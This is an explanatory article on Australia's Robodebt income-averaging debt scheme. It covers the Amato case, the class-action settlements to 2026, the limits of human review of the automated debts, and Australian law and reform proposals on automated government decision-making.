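**The penalty had no legal basis.** DHS could add the 10 per cent penalty only to a debt that existed, so without a debt there could be no penalty. Amato's lawyers also argued that neither of the grounds in section 1228B applied to her, because she had not withheld required information or knowingly or recklessly misreported her income. DHS instructed officers to add the penalty when a person had not supplied information about their income, and officers applied this instruction to someone who did not know that DHS had asked for the information.

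Her lawyers also objected to the seizure of her refund. Section 1230C required DHS to try other methods first, such as arranging repayment by instalments. They argued that DHS could not claim to have tried when it had never managed to contact her.

### What the consent orders settled

On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made orders, agreed to by both sides, declaring that the government had not validly demanded the debt because the information its decision-maker had could not support a conclusion that Amato owed the amount claimed under sections 1222A and 1223.

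A declaration is a court's formal statement of the legal position between the parties. In Amato's case the parties agreed on the wording, so the judge did not have to decide between competing arguments. The orders settled the legal status of Amato's debt but did not cancel anyone else's. They also carry less weight as a precedent than a reasoned judgment would, because the court did not test the government's best arguments for averaging.

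Still, the government could hardly keep defending the same calculation in other people's cases. Victoria Legal Aid argued that every debt based on averaging alone was unlawful and that the government should refund what people had paid. Carney (2019), the law professor whose earlier article had set out the objections to averaging, predicted that it would probably have to do so. The government announced refunds six months later. Until then, it admitted in court that it had no legal basis for averaged debts but denied that it had to return the money.

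### The class action

The private law firm Gordon Legal began the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* on 19 November 2019, the day the government announced the end of averaging. Amato's case had concerned only her own debt, while the class action sought money for a group that eventually numbered about 648,000 people. It therefore raised questions her case had left open.

Its main claim was unjust enrichment, under which someone who gained money at another's expense without a legal reason may have to give it back. For this claim, the claimants did not have to prove that anyone had acted carelessly or dishonestly. A second claim, in negligence, sought damages for financial loss and distress.

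The government defended the first claim by arguing that some people, including four of the six leading the case, really had been overpaid. It said an actual overpayment gave it a "juristic reason" to keep the money even though it had calculated the debt unlawfully. Under this argument, the government would have kept the A$2,600 from the man with steady wages in the earlier example. The claimants replied that Australian law recognised no such defence.

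The court did not have to choose, because the government had refunded most of the disputed money by the time the parties settled. Justice Murphy recorded refunds of A$707.9 million in his 2021 judgment for the Federal Court of Australia. The remaining claim was largely for interest.

The lawyers also wanted to prove that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, which could have led to additional damages. In August 2020, Murphy refused their first attempt to add this claim because they had not set out the allegations in enough detail. He allowed a revised version in September. The parties settled on 16 November 2020, the first day of the trial.

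The government agreed to pay A$112 million without admitting liability. That sum included legal costs, and Murphy approved A$8.4 million for running the case. About 394,000 people were to share the rest, an average of roughly A$260 each before distribution costs. Each person's share depended on how much money the government had taken and how long it had kept it. Murphy considered the settlement very favourable because he doubted the negligence claim would succeed and saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

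Murphy was less comfortable about some 202,000 people who would get nothing but would lose their right to sue. DHS had calculated most of their debts from payslips and bank statements they had supplied, not from an average. Their lawyers argued that these debts were also tainted, because people had handed over the documents in response to a Robodebt letter or an unlawful debt. Murphy thought the argument would probably fail because the debts rested on accurate information about what people had earned. He approved the settlement on 11 June 2021 but gave the 680 people who had objected another chance to leave the class action and keep their right to sue.

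The settlement also extended the concession in Amato's case to the whole group. The court declared that a debt decision was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax office data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned the same income each fortnight. The government could still use an average when it had such evidence, for example if an employer confirmed that the person's wage had been the same every fortnight.

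### The second settlement

The Royal Commission published thousands of documents about the scheme, many of which the class action's lawyers had not seen when they settled. In September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked the court for permission to appeal late against the 2021 approval of the settlement. They argued that the judge would not have approved A$112 million if he had seen the new evidence about what officials knew.

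They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong involving the deliberate or reckless misuse of public power. According to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, they would have had to prove that a public officer acted beyond their powers and either knew the act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. They would also have had to prove that the officer intended harm, knew it was likely, or was recklessly indifferent to the risk, and that the act caused damage.

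The claim concerned four senior DHS officials, including the secretary and chief counsel, and a deputy secretary of DSS. By the time Beach considered it, the National Anti-Corruption Commission had cleared the DHS secretary and chief counsel of corrupt conduct. Those findings did not decide the civil claim, which depended on a different test that reckless indifference could satisfy.

The appeal never reached a hearing, although Lawyers Weekly's *Australia's largest class action settlement to be assessed despite objections* called it successful. The parties agreed to settle at mediation in July 2025 and signed the settlement on 3 September. On top of the original A$112 million, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments.

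Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. With both sides' consent, he set aside the 2021 orders approving the first settlement but left in place the separate order declaring the debt decisions invalid. People kept the money they had already received.

He thought misfeasance would have been difficult to prove against individual officials, though the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known. If the claimants had succeeded against the officials, he expected "smooth sailing" in making the government liable for the officials' actions. He was assessing whether the settlement was fair and did not find that anyone had committed misfeasance. The court had not heard the officials defend themselves at a trial.

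The new settlement pays people for the harm the debts caused, where the first had mostly compensated them for the time the government held their money. Eligible people can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment:

| Claimant | Fixed payment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid an averaged debt, including people who paid more than DHS later found they owed | A$1,750 | None |
| Paid nothing towards an averaged debt, or paid no more than DHS later found they owed | A$1,000 | Proof that the debt caused a loss the settlement covers |
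| Close relative or partner of someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to | None; individual assessment only | Proof of the relationship, the link to the debt and a resulting psychiatric illness |

Individual assessments can bring much larger payments, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. But claimants must document harm that may have happened a decade ago, and one objector pointed out that many could not afford medical help at the time. Beach expected the administrator to take a sensible approach to missing records. People whose debts DHS had calculated entirely from their own payslips or bank statements are again excluded.

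Unlike the 2021 settlement, this one required people to register. About 116,000 people, or roughly 34 per cent, had registered by the time of the hearing. Beach did not treat the rate as a measure of what people thought of the settlement, because many of those eligible may struggle with any official process.

Omni Bridgeway, which financed the attempt to reopen the case, asked for 15 per cent of the compensation, or A$71.25 million. Beach allowed it A$35 million. He accepted that the case might not have gone ahead without the company's money, but found that its funding agreements had exposed it to less risk than its full litigation budget suggested.

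Beach ordered the government to pay the A$475 million within ten business days. The claims process had not yet begun. The projections before him showed that everyone who chose a fixed payment would receive it by February 2027, and people who chose an individual assessment would receive theirs by the end of July 2028.

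## Would human review have prevented the unlawful debts?

Human review would have prevented most of the unlawful debts if officials had looked for each person's fortnightly earnings and dropped the case when they found no evidence of an overpayment. It would not have prevented them if officials had still applied the averaging rule. DHS officers averaged income by hand in 2015, and in 2018 an officer raised the debt that Deanna Amato later challenged in court.

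### What the Royal Commission found about automation

In chapter 17 of its report, on automated decision-making, the Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" under OCI, the 2016 version of the scheme. DHS therefore sent out unreviewed debts based on wrong or wrongly applied data. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes this passage as the core of the scheme's failure. The Commission also called the decision to remove human intervention "a key factor" in the harm, as Information Age reported in *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

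Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted by IDM, said the key message was that "there should have been a human in the loop". That goes further than the Commission's findings. The Commission described the lack of human intervention as one key factor, and only in OCI, not in the versions before and after it. In a passage quoted by iTnews, it also blamed careless design, design frameworks that were missing or ignored, and the suppression of concerns. Its finding that averaging broke social security law did not depend on whether a computer or a person did the calculation.

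Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes accepted in her report that automated systems could make government decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent "when done well", according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. Neither of the two recommendations in the report's chapter on automated decision-making requires an official to check each automated decision before it takes effect.

The chapter calls for systems designed "with human agency at its centre". This could mean assigning a caseworker to every file, or having identifiable people control the rules and answer for them. In its 2023 response to the Commission, the Australian Government promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services". The word "back" suggests that the old process worked because people ran it, which is only partly true.

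### Missing caseworkers or an unlawful rule?

One explanation for the unlawful debts is that DHS had removed the people who would have caught them. Murray and colleagues argue that saving money cannot justify removing human oversight altogether. An officer who saw that someone had worked for six months and then claimed Austudy might have realised that averaging their income over the year made no sense.

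The other explanation is that DHS adopted an unlawful rule of evidence. It treated an averaged annual income as proof of what a person earned each fortnight, and automation let it repeat this mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Murray and colleagues also lean toward this explanation when they write that the wrongs would never have occurred if DHS had designed the system to uphold the law.

The scheme's history offers a rough test, because DHS changed the amount of staff work several times while keeping the rule. If the lack of caseworkers caused the unlawful debts, they should be rare in the versions that gave officers a larger role. If the rule caused them, they should appear in every version that used averaging by default, and their number should depend mostly on how many cases DHS processed. The table combines what is known about each version with the review counts from the Australian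 Government's response.

| Version | What officers did | Did DHS seek payroll records before averaging? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Investigated every selected case | Generally yes | About 20,000 a year |
| Manual version, 2015 | Took calls and calculated debts | No | 100,000 |
| OCI, 2016 | Handled cases the system referred | No | 220,439 |
| Later versions, from early 2017 | Phoned people who had not replied and handled disputes, at least under the 2017 version | Not as a matter of course | 928,751 |

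DHS raised averaged debts under every version of the scheme from 2015 onwards. About four in five of the roughly 1.15 million reviews under OCI and its successors came after DHS had started to put staff back into the process. These comprised 681,292 reviews under the version that began in early 2017 and 247,459 under the one that began in October 2018.

This comparison is limited because a review did not always end in a debt, and the counts do not show how many of the later debts relied on averaging. The phone calls and clearer letters of 2017 may well have reduced that share, but averaging continued until the government changed the rule in November 2019.

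#### What the old process got right

Practice before 2015 seems to support the view that removing caseworkers led to the unlawful debts. Officers generally obtained fortnightly payroll records, so they had little need to average a person's annual income across fortnights. Those records protected recipients from inaccurate debts, and DHS needed officers to get them.

If DHS had kept the officers but given them only the annual earnings total, they could not have worked out the fortnightly earnings any better than the software did. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina compares Robodebt to giving a task to an underqualified employee. The comparison is a little misleading, since no employee could have done this task with the information supplied. She is more convincing when she blames the people who misjudged what the software could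 do.

The evidence was sometimes easy to get. Amato's employer and bank, for example, replied quickly. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid told the court that DHS had made its demand without "any real evaluation of the evidence" and without the employer's information, which it could have obtained beforehand.

At a Senate hearing, DHS official McNamara said the department had no plans to return staff to their old role, according to The Canberra Times' *DHS resists calls to restore staff to robo-debt program in Senate hearing*. He argued that a compliance officer given the wrong data would not reach the right result either, and noted that under the manual system, staff had not chosen who received the first letter.

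McNamara was right that a reviewer could not repair bad data just by looking at it, but under the old process officers could also contact the employer, a step DHS had dropped. Karen Healy, national president of the Australian Association of Social Workers, told the hearing that the loss of human oversight had also undermined public confidence in the system. A phone call with an officer might have helped preserve that confidence, even where the officer had no better evidence of a person's pay.

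#### Officers who applied the averaging rule

In the manual version of the scheme in 2015, the debts that officers raised by averaging income themselves had the same legal defect as the ones the software raised later. This is the clearest evidence against the explanation that removing caseworkers caused the unlawful debts.

Amato's debt, the subject of the test case that led to the end of averaging, shows how little a later human check could achieve. After two unanswered calls, an officer followed DHS's instructions and raised the debt using her averaged income. When she queried it in 2019, staff corrected one fortnight and kept the average for the rest.

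Officers also made mistakes, as in the first manual reassessment of Ms H's debt. Glenn reported that an officer wrongly marked an online assessment as complete in the case of Ms C, the student with several casual employers. Ms C then received a letter stating that she owed nothing, but when she asked about it at a Centrelink office, staff told her the letter was wrong.

#### Where a caseworker would have helped

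The loss of caseworkers still mattered. An officer would have found the problem by asking Mr S, the security guard, whether he had earned the same amount every fortnight. Everyone who replied in 2015 spoke to an officer who could have asked this, but many people who replied under OCI never spoke to one.

A caseworker could also have caught faults unrelated to averaging, such as income counted twice because one employer appeared under two names. With a lawful rule about averaging, software could still have calculated a false debt from the duplicated income.

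The missing-caseworker explanation is harder to apply to people who did not reply. An officer could not ask them anything, so the result depended on what the rules required next. Until 2015, the next step was generally to contact the employer, but from then on it was to average the person's income.

DHS could have programmed the same software to close a case or send it to an officer to investigate when there was no fortnightly income evidence. That would have prevented averaged debts even with the letters and calculations fully automated. But the expected savings depended on averaging without officers, so it is hard to treat the averaging rule and the staff cuts as unrelated causes.

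The debts were invalid because the rule was unlawful, but automation was much of the reason there were so many. In 2016 DHS sent OCI debt notices to 126,571 people, according to figures it gave Glenn, even though the full launch did not come until September. At the rate they used to investigate cases, officers making the same legal error would have taken more than six years to reach as many people.

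### Income apportionment

A much older Centrelink practice makes it hard to argue that experienced staff with proper documents would have kept the system lawful. Until 7 December 2020, social security law assigned wages to the fortnight in which a person earned them. Employers' pay periods often overlapped two Centrelink fortnights, and a payslip might not show which days the person had worked. Staff therefore spread the pay across the fortnights that the pay period overlapped. This practice, called income apportionment, was separate from Robodebt's income averaging.

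Under the invented rates used earlier, the full payment is A$500 a fortnight, the free area is A$100 and the taper is 50 cents in the dollar. A woman earns A$700 in the first week of a two-week pay period and then loses her job. The second week of that pay period falls in a new Centrelink fortnight, for which she claims a payment. She earns nothing in the new fortnight, so she is entitled to A$500. If staff assign half the payslip to each fortnight, they count A$350 as income in the new one and reduce her entitlement to A$375. If Centrelink has already paid her in full, she appears to owe A$125.

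Apportionment could also help people. If the same woman is on payment in both fortnights, she is entitled to A$200 for the first and A$500 for the second, a total of A$700. Spreading her pay evenly gives an entitlement of A$375 for each fortnight, a total of A$750, so she would receive A$50 too much.

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined the practice in *Lessons in lawfulness* (2023). His office announced in a media release, *Ombudsman's Investigation* (2023), that Services Australia and DSS had misinterpreted the Act and applied it unlawfully from at least 2003 until the law changed in December 2020. As a result, they assessed some people's wages in the wrong fortnight.

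The error began long before Robodebt and lasted at least 17 years. Staff had the payslips that Robodebt's recipients struggled to find, and they could talk to the person concerned. They still applied the wrong rule because their agencies had taught them it was correct. A second official checking the arithmetic would have confirmed the result.

The agencies were slow to address the problem even after they noticed it. Services Australia paused debt raising in July 2021, according to the Department of Social Services' *Statement historic income apportionment*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Income apportionment* records that the two agencies told the Ombudsman about the issue in February 2023, 19 months later. The Solicitor-General had advised them first to see whether the lawyers they had consulted could agree on a clear legal position. If specialist lawyers needed help to settle the question,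 a caseworker with many files to process was unlikely to notice the problem.

Anderson's second report, *Accountability in Action* (2023), examined how the agencies had handled the consequences for the people affected, and recommended a remediation strategy for those whose debts or payments were wrong. The agencies accepted all eight of its recommendations. In 2025 the Full Federal Court considered apportionment in *Chaplin*, and Parliament later passed a law validating past calculations, alongside a payment scheme. A retrospective law can change the status of old debts, but it does not mean that staff had been checking whether the practice was lawful.

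When Justice Murphy approved the class action settlement in 2021, he assumed that debts calculated from payslips rested on accurate information. Apportionment also complicates that assumption, because the Ombudsman found in 2023 that staff could assign money from an accurate payslip to the wrong fortnight. Some people left out of the settlement may have had debts of this kind, but the finding does not show how many.

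Caseworkers' use of apportionment is weaker evidence against the accuracy of human review than against its lawfulness. Apportionment could shift a person's wages only within a pay period, usually days or weeks long, while Robodebt could count August wages as income in the following January. Caseworkers using payslips probably made much smaller errors than software using an annual total, even though both methods were unlawful.

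### Can a human check make a bad system harder to stop?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring oversight could do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency could point to the official overseeing the algorithm as a safeguard. If the system then caused harm, the agency and its suppliers could blame the frontline worker who had failed to stop it.

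Green proposed moving the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

His point about legitimacy fits Robodebt well. Glenn welcomed the changes of early 2017, including the larger role for officers. He recommended that DHS warn people that averaged debts might be less accurate and help some of them obtain records, but he did not recommend that it stop averaging. DHS resumed the scheme and conducted most of its reviews afterwards. More human contact made the scheme easier to use and defend, but the unlawful rule stayed in place. In their "last resort" argument, officials similarly used the caution of past caseworkers to justify routine averaging by software.

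The point about blame fits Robodebt less well. The government mostly held recipients responsible, arguing that they had been given a chance to correct their figures, and the later inquiries focused on ministers and senior officials. Frontline staff risked being blamed for individual errors, as the officer in Amato's case might have been, but they were not the main target.

Experiments on how people treat automated advice have had mixed results. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) report three studies in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last of them using civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and were no more likely to follow the algorithm's. This counts against the idea that officials simply defer to computers, but the participants had no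 manager instructing them to apply the result. Amato's officer had such instructions and could use the average without trusting it.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner, Melody Huang and colleagues (2025) report a field trial of real bail decisions in Wisconsin. It covered about 1,900 criminal cases in which chance determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. The judge had other information about the case and full authority to disagree. DHS officers applying the averaging rule often had neither, so the trial gives little support for the kind of check DHS used. Predicting how a defendant will behave is also a different task from establishing what someone earned.

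### What a reviewer would have needed

Some reviews did correct Robodebt's errors. Officers who used payslips or other evidence took thousands of dollars off the debts of people who had complained to the Ombudsman, and tribunal members set averaged debts aside. One advantage those reviewers had over the officer in Amato's case was evidence the software had not used. A reviewer who has just a person's annual income can only repeat the software's averaging. A useful review of Amato's debt would have started by writing to her employer, which DHS did only 16 months after raising the debt.

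DHS gave its staff little reason to spend the time needed to get that evidence. According to Royal Commission report extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the people making decisions about the scheme measured its success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. An officer who held a case open to look for payroll records would have made the result more accurate but lowered both figures.

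A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree with the automated result. In 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers could not check results against evidence on file. If so, they had the information but could not use it. Glenn proposed a modest remedy. When people reported that they had stopped working for an employer, DHS should check its own records to see whether it had already confirmed this. Officers would also have needed permission to close a case with no debt when no more evidence was available.

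The review has to reach people who do not complain. DHS told Glenn that complaints about OCI amounted to less than 1 per cent of the letters it had sent. He thought the number might be low because reassessments were resolving many people's problems, but he also found that some unhappy recipients had never complained officially, or had complained without it being recorded as a complaint. Someone whose letter went to an old address could not ask for a reassessment of a debt they did not know about. If a person did not respond, OCI averaged their income without a reassessment. DHS would have learned more from checking a random sample of those cases against payroll records than it did from complaints.

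Finally, human review can prevent unlawful debts only if the rule itself is lawful or the reviewer is free to reject it. Caseworkers alone would not have been enough to prevent unlawful debts from apportionment. They had documents and could speak to recipients, but it was not their job to decide whether the agency had misread the Act. The 2021 court declaration allowed averaging only with evidence of steady pay, and under that rule an officer could have usefully checked for that evidence.

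Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal came closest to having everything a reviewer needed, including the freedom to reject DHS's reading of the law. But they reviewed only the debts that people appealed, and their decisions did not change how DHS treated everyone else.

Carney similarly argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms that followed give individuals better protection but do little about the more powerful structural reasons why governments adopt harmful automated systems. For Robodebt, one of those reasons was a savings target that DHS could not meet if officers had to find out what each person had earned.

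## When may a computer make a government decision under Australian law?

A federal agency may let a computer make a decision when an Act of Parliament authorises it. The law then treats the computer's decision as made by the official who holds the power, and it must meet the same legal conditions as a decision the official made in person. These authorisations appear in separate Acts. No general law governs how agencies must explain, check or correct automated decisions, although the government promised in 2023 to develop one.

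### How an Act authorises a computer decision

Social security law gives most decision-making powers to the secretary of DSS, who delegates them to staff. Section 6A(1) of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* also lets the secretary arrange to use computer programs, under the secretary's control, for any purpose for which the secretary may make decisions under social security law. Under section 6A(2), a decision a program makes under such an arrangement counts as the secretary's own.

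Lawyers call this second step deeming, which means treating something as true for legal purposes whether or not it is. Even if the secretary has never heard of the person concerned, that person can challenge the decision as if the secretary had made it, and the agency cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the program.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal bills, regards deeming as the usual approach. It suggests naming the minister, a senior figure such as the head of the department, or the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity, as the deemed decision-maker. The choice depends on who holds the power and responsibility under the rest of the Act.

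Section 6A covers any decision the secretary may make, from a simple calculation to a judgement about someone's excuse for missing a deadline. But the parliamentary committees that scrutinise bills now generally expect the Act itself to identify which decisions a computer may make, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025). The office also advises agencies to consider not automating some functions, such as reviewing other decisions, and recommends a duty to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them.

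That advice shapes new provisions but does not change existing ones such as section 6A. Parliament can still go further than the advice, as it would under a 2026 disability insurance bill. iTnews reported that the bill allows computers to make "evaluative determinations".

Some Acts also provide a way to correct a computer's decision. The *Migration Act 1958*, for example, lets the minister replace certain computer-made decisions, but only with ones more favourable to the applicant. Section 6A has no such clause, so a person who disputes an automated social security decision relies on the ordinary reviews inside the agency and then at the tribunal.

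### Why the power to use a computer is not evidence of a debt

Section 6A determines who made a decision, but whether that decision was correct, or had any evidence behind it, depends on the rest of the law.

The worker in the earlier example earned A$26,000 in half a year and then went on payment. If a program operating under section 6A divides her income by 26 and finds that she owes A$5,850, the law treats the secretary as having reached that conclusion. But doing the same division personally would not have given the secretary any evidence of what the worker earned in the fortnights when she was on payment. An overpayment is a debt under the *Social Security Act 1991* only if the person was not entitled to the money, and section 6A does not change that test.

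Section 6A would have caused no difficulty if the program had held her actual earnings for each fortnight. It could then have compared them with her declarations, found no overpayment and closed the case without anyone at DHS looking at it. It could also have calculated a valid debt for someone who had been overpaid. Full automation can therefore be lawful when the computer has the facts the legal test requires.

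The court order in Deanna Amato's case fits this reading. It referred to the information available to the decision-maker, an officer who had raised the debt. A program acting on the same annual total would have had the same gap in its evidence. The secretary would have been legally responsible for the mistake, because the program's decision would have been deemed the secretary's.

Section 6A is wide enough to let a program decide whether to charge the 10 per cent penalty, but the program would have to apply the grounds in the Act. The online system did not properly apply them with its single question about "personal factors".

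### Is an automated letter a decision?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter amounted to a decision. Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. A tax officer entered details into a program that produced a letter from a template. The letter stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, and Pintarich paid it. The tax office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

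Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision generally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had not reached the conclusion it expressed. Pintarich therefore could not hold the office to it.

Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions, which may involve little or no human thought. On the majority's approach, an agency may be able to disown a letter that looked final, even though the person who received it could not see what the officer was thinking.

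The majority considered the facts unusual and did not expect the problem to arise often. The case was not decided under a deeming provision like section 6A. Where Parliament has provided that a program's decision counts as an official's, a court has less reason to look for a human mental process. There is more doubt where an agency uses software without such a provision, or where an officer sends a computer-drafted letter without reading it closely.

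The reasoning in *Pintarich* helped the agency because the automated letter favoured the taxpayer, but it could hurt an agency that sends an automated debt notice. In *Hangan*, the 1982 case that Amato's lawyers relied on, the court held that an official had to determine that money was recoverable before trying to recover it. If software sent a demand that no one had considered, and no Act deemed the demand to be an official's decision, the government might be unable to show that anyone had made that determination. The Robodebt litigation never tested this argument because the government conceded the case on the lack of evidence.

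### What the Royal Commission recommended

Catherine Holmes made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. In the first, numbered 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed that the government consider changing the law to create a consistent framework for automation in government services. It added three standards for any agency that automates decisions:

- People affected should have a clear path to seek review.
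- Departmental websites should disclose the use of automation and explain in plain language how the process works.
- Agencies should make business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

The standards respond to failures in Robodebt. Recipients could already appeal, but many had no clear ground for doing so because DHS had not explained its calculation. A plain explanation might also have stopped Mr S, the security guard, from confirming his annual total.

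Publishing the rules would have let outside experts spot the problem sooner, but someone with power over DHS would still have had to act on their criticism. The department kept averaging income for more than two and a half years after the Ombudsman described the method publicly.

To address that gap, Holmes proposed in Recommendation 17.2 that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would examine each process's technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. Her list does not expressly include lawfulness, although Robodebt's central defect was that it was unlawful. But an auditor checking the technical rules against the Act could hardly avoid considering it.

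Both recommendations ask the government only to "consider" the main reform, so a government could accept them, hold a consultation and decide against legislating without strictly breaking its commitment. The three standards in 17.1 are firmer because Holmes said they should apply wherever an agency uses automated decision-making.

### The response of November 2023, and the missing recommendation

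The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) committed the government to developing "a comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for automated decisions, in line with the Commission's principles, but gave no date. The government accepted some of the Commission's recommendations outright and others "in principle", which meant that it would pursue the same objective in another way or needed to think further.

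The Commission's list refers to 57 recommendations, while the government counted 56. The difference is the last item, which has no number. In it, Holmes wrote that Parliament should repeal section 34 of the *Freedom of Information Act 1982*, which exempts Cabinet documents from public access. She wanted ministers to keep a Cabinet document confidential only where they could identify a public interest reason.

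The government called this item a "closing observation" and rejected it, arguing that ministers need to speak frankly in private if they are to defend decisions together in public. Because it didn't count the item as a recommendation, the government could claim to have accepted every recommendation. The item is directly relevant to Robodebt because Cabinet approved the scheme based on a document that left out averaging, and the exemption makes such an omission harder for outsiders to discover.

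### The case for automation

In the same response, the government wrote that it wanted to keep the "speed, cost and efficiency benefits" of automation and AI, and it saw opportunities to improve services and the economy. Many critics accept much of this. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Kate Chaney, who later introduced the bill on automated decisions, told Parliament that automation done well can process routine decisions faster and more consistently than a person, and free public servants for cases that need judgement. UTS (2026), a Sydney university whose researchers criticised the disability insurance bill, also accepted that people do not always make better decisions than machines.

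The argument for letting a computer decide is strongest for decisions such as paying a Medicare rebate after a visit to the doctor, one of the examples in Chaney's policy paper. The program applies a fixed rule to facts it already has, and a claimant would gain little from waiting weeks for an official to approve the payment.

Robodebt's promised savings depended on skipping the search for payroll records, so they are a poor guide to how much money lawful automation can save. A program that sent uncertain cases to an officer would still have reduced the work of writing letters and doing calculations.

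Consistency is also valuable only if the rule is right, because a program repeats a legal error in every case it handles. These errors should be easier to trace and fix because every case follows the same instructions, but DHS did not use that advantage under Robodebt.

### From consultation to a promised framework

The Attorney-General's Department began work on the framework with a consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), which discussed options for reforming the law. The department invited views on transparency and safeguards from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. In an August 2025 summary, it said it was still "considering the development" of a framework. This was more tentative than the commitment the government had made almost two years earlier.

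The government next acted publicly on 20 July 2026, when it made the framework one of five priorities for AI safety and assigned the Attorney-General to develop it. According to *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the government had not settled which systems the rules would cover, whether contractors would have to follow them, what explanations people would receive, how appeals would work or who would enforce the rules. Most of the questions that recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 had raised three years earlier were still open.

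The framework is meant to prevent another Robodebt, but placing the work under AI safety means it might not cover a similar scheme, because Robodebt used fixed rules and no AI. According to Chaney, the government's administrative policy on AI already leaves out ordinary rules-based software. The announcement referred to automated decision-making generally, so the framework could still cover such software.

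### Kate Chaney's bill

Chaney, the independent member for Curtin in Western Australia, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* on 7 September 2026. Another independent, Monique Ryan, seconded it. Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 but implemented neither.

OPAX, a website that tracks federal politics, describes the bill in a machine-written summary, which it warns may contain errors. On that account, the bill covers significant automated action by federal bodies and does not itself authorise any automation. An agency would still need a power such as section 6A. The main requirements would be:

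- **Limits:** Agencies could not automate unlawfully, and generally could not automate discretionary judgements, though the bill allows some exceptions.
- **Risk assessment:** An agency would have to assess the risks before automating a decision the bill covers.
- **Notice and reasons:** People affected would receive notice and a meaningful explanation.
- **Override:** For high-risk automation, a person would have to be able to override the result, and existing ways to seek review would remain.
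- **Oversight:** The government would keep a public register of systems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman would be able to review and audit them.

Chaney (2026) had set out the thinking behind these ideas six months earlier in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, which proposed stricter safeguards for decisions that seriously affect a person's rights, such as cancelling a Centrelink payment. A decision could also be high-risk because it is complex or has little human oversight. Low-risk decisions might not need a right of review, which would reduce agencies' costs.

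In her paper, Chaney also called for agencies to publish details of each system, including pre-launch test results and the weight given to each factor. She would allow a few exceptions, for example where publication would help people manipulate the system. Agencies would give explanations in plain English, with a technical version on request. She thought some AI systems might be unlawful because nobody could explain their results well enough.

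#### Would the bill have stopped Robodebt?

A ban on unlawful automation would have added little by itself, because averaging was already unlawful and officials denied this. The bar on automating discretion would have been more relevant to the penalty, which depended on judging whether someone had a reasonable excuse, than to the main calculation, which simply divided an annual total by 26.

A risk assessment could have helped if DHS had done it honestly and tested a sample of averaged debts. But an agency can easily ignore an assessment that only it writes and reads, and DHS went ahead with Robodebt despite the results of its 2015 pilot.

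How much the override clause would help depends on whether anyone has to look at the case. OPAX's summary says officials should be able to override a decision, while Chaney's paper proposed that a person should also have to check high-risk decisions. If officials could step in but did not have to, a recipient who never received the letter would be no better off than under OCI. Even a compulsory check would work only if the officer could obtain payroll records and reject the averaging rule.

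The paper also proposed that outside reviewers be able to remake the decision themselves instead of sending the person back through the same program. The tribunal members who set averaged debts aside already had that power, which let them apply their own reading of the law. Rerunning the software would not have allowed this.

The Ombudsman's own lawyers identified Robodebt's unlawfulness in March 2017, but his office left their conclusion out of the published report. Chaney therefore attributes more of the failure to missing oversight than the record supports when she argues in her paper that, without proper independent oversight, nobody identified or fixed the unlawfulness. The bill would give the Ombudsman's office new audit functions, which could bring regular checks and technical expertise, but the Ombudsman would also have to be willing to publish an unwelcome legal conclusion.

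#### Support and prospects

Chaney surveyed people in her electorate and received 761 responses. More than 80 per cent were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions. Nearly 80 per cent supported mandatory rules in legislation, and nearly 65 per cent supported publishing details of how each system works. The respondents came from one electorate and chose to answer a survey about automation, so the figures may not reflect national opinion.

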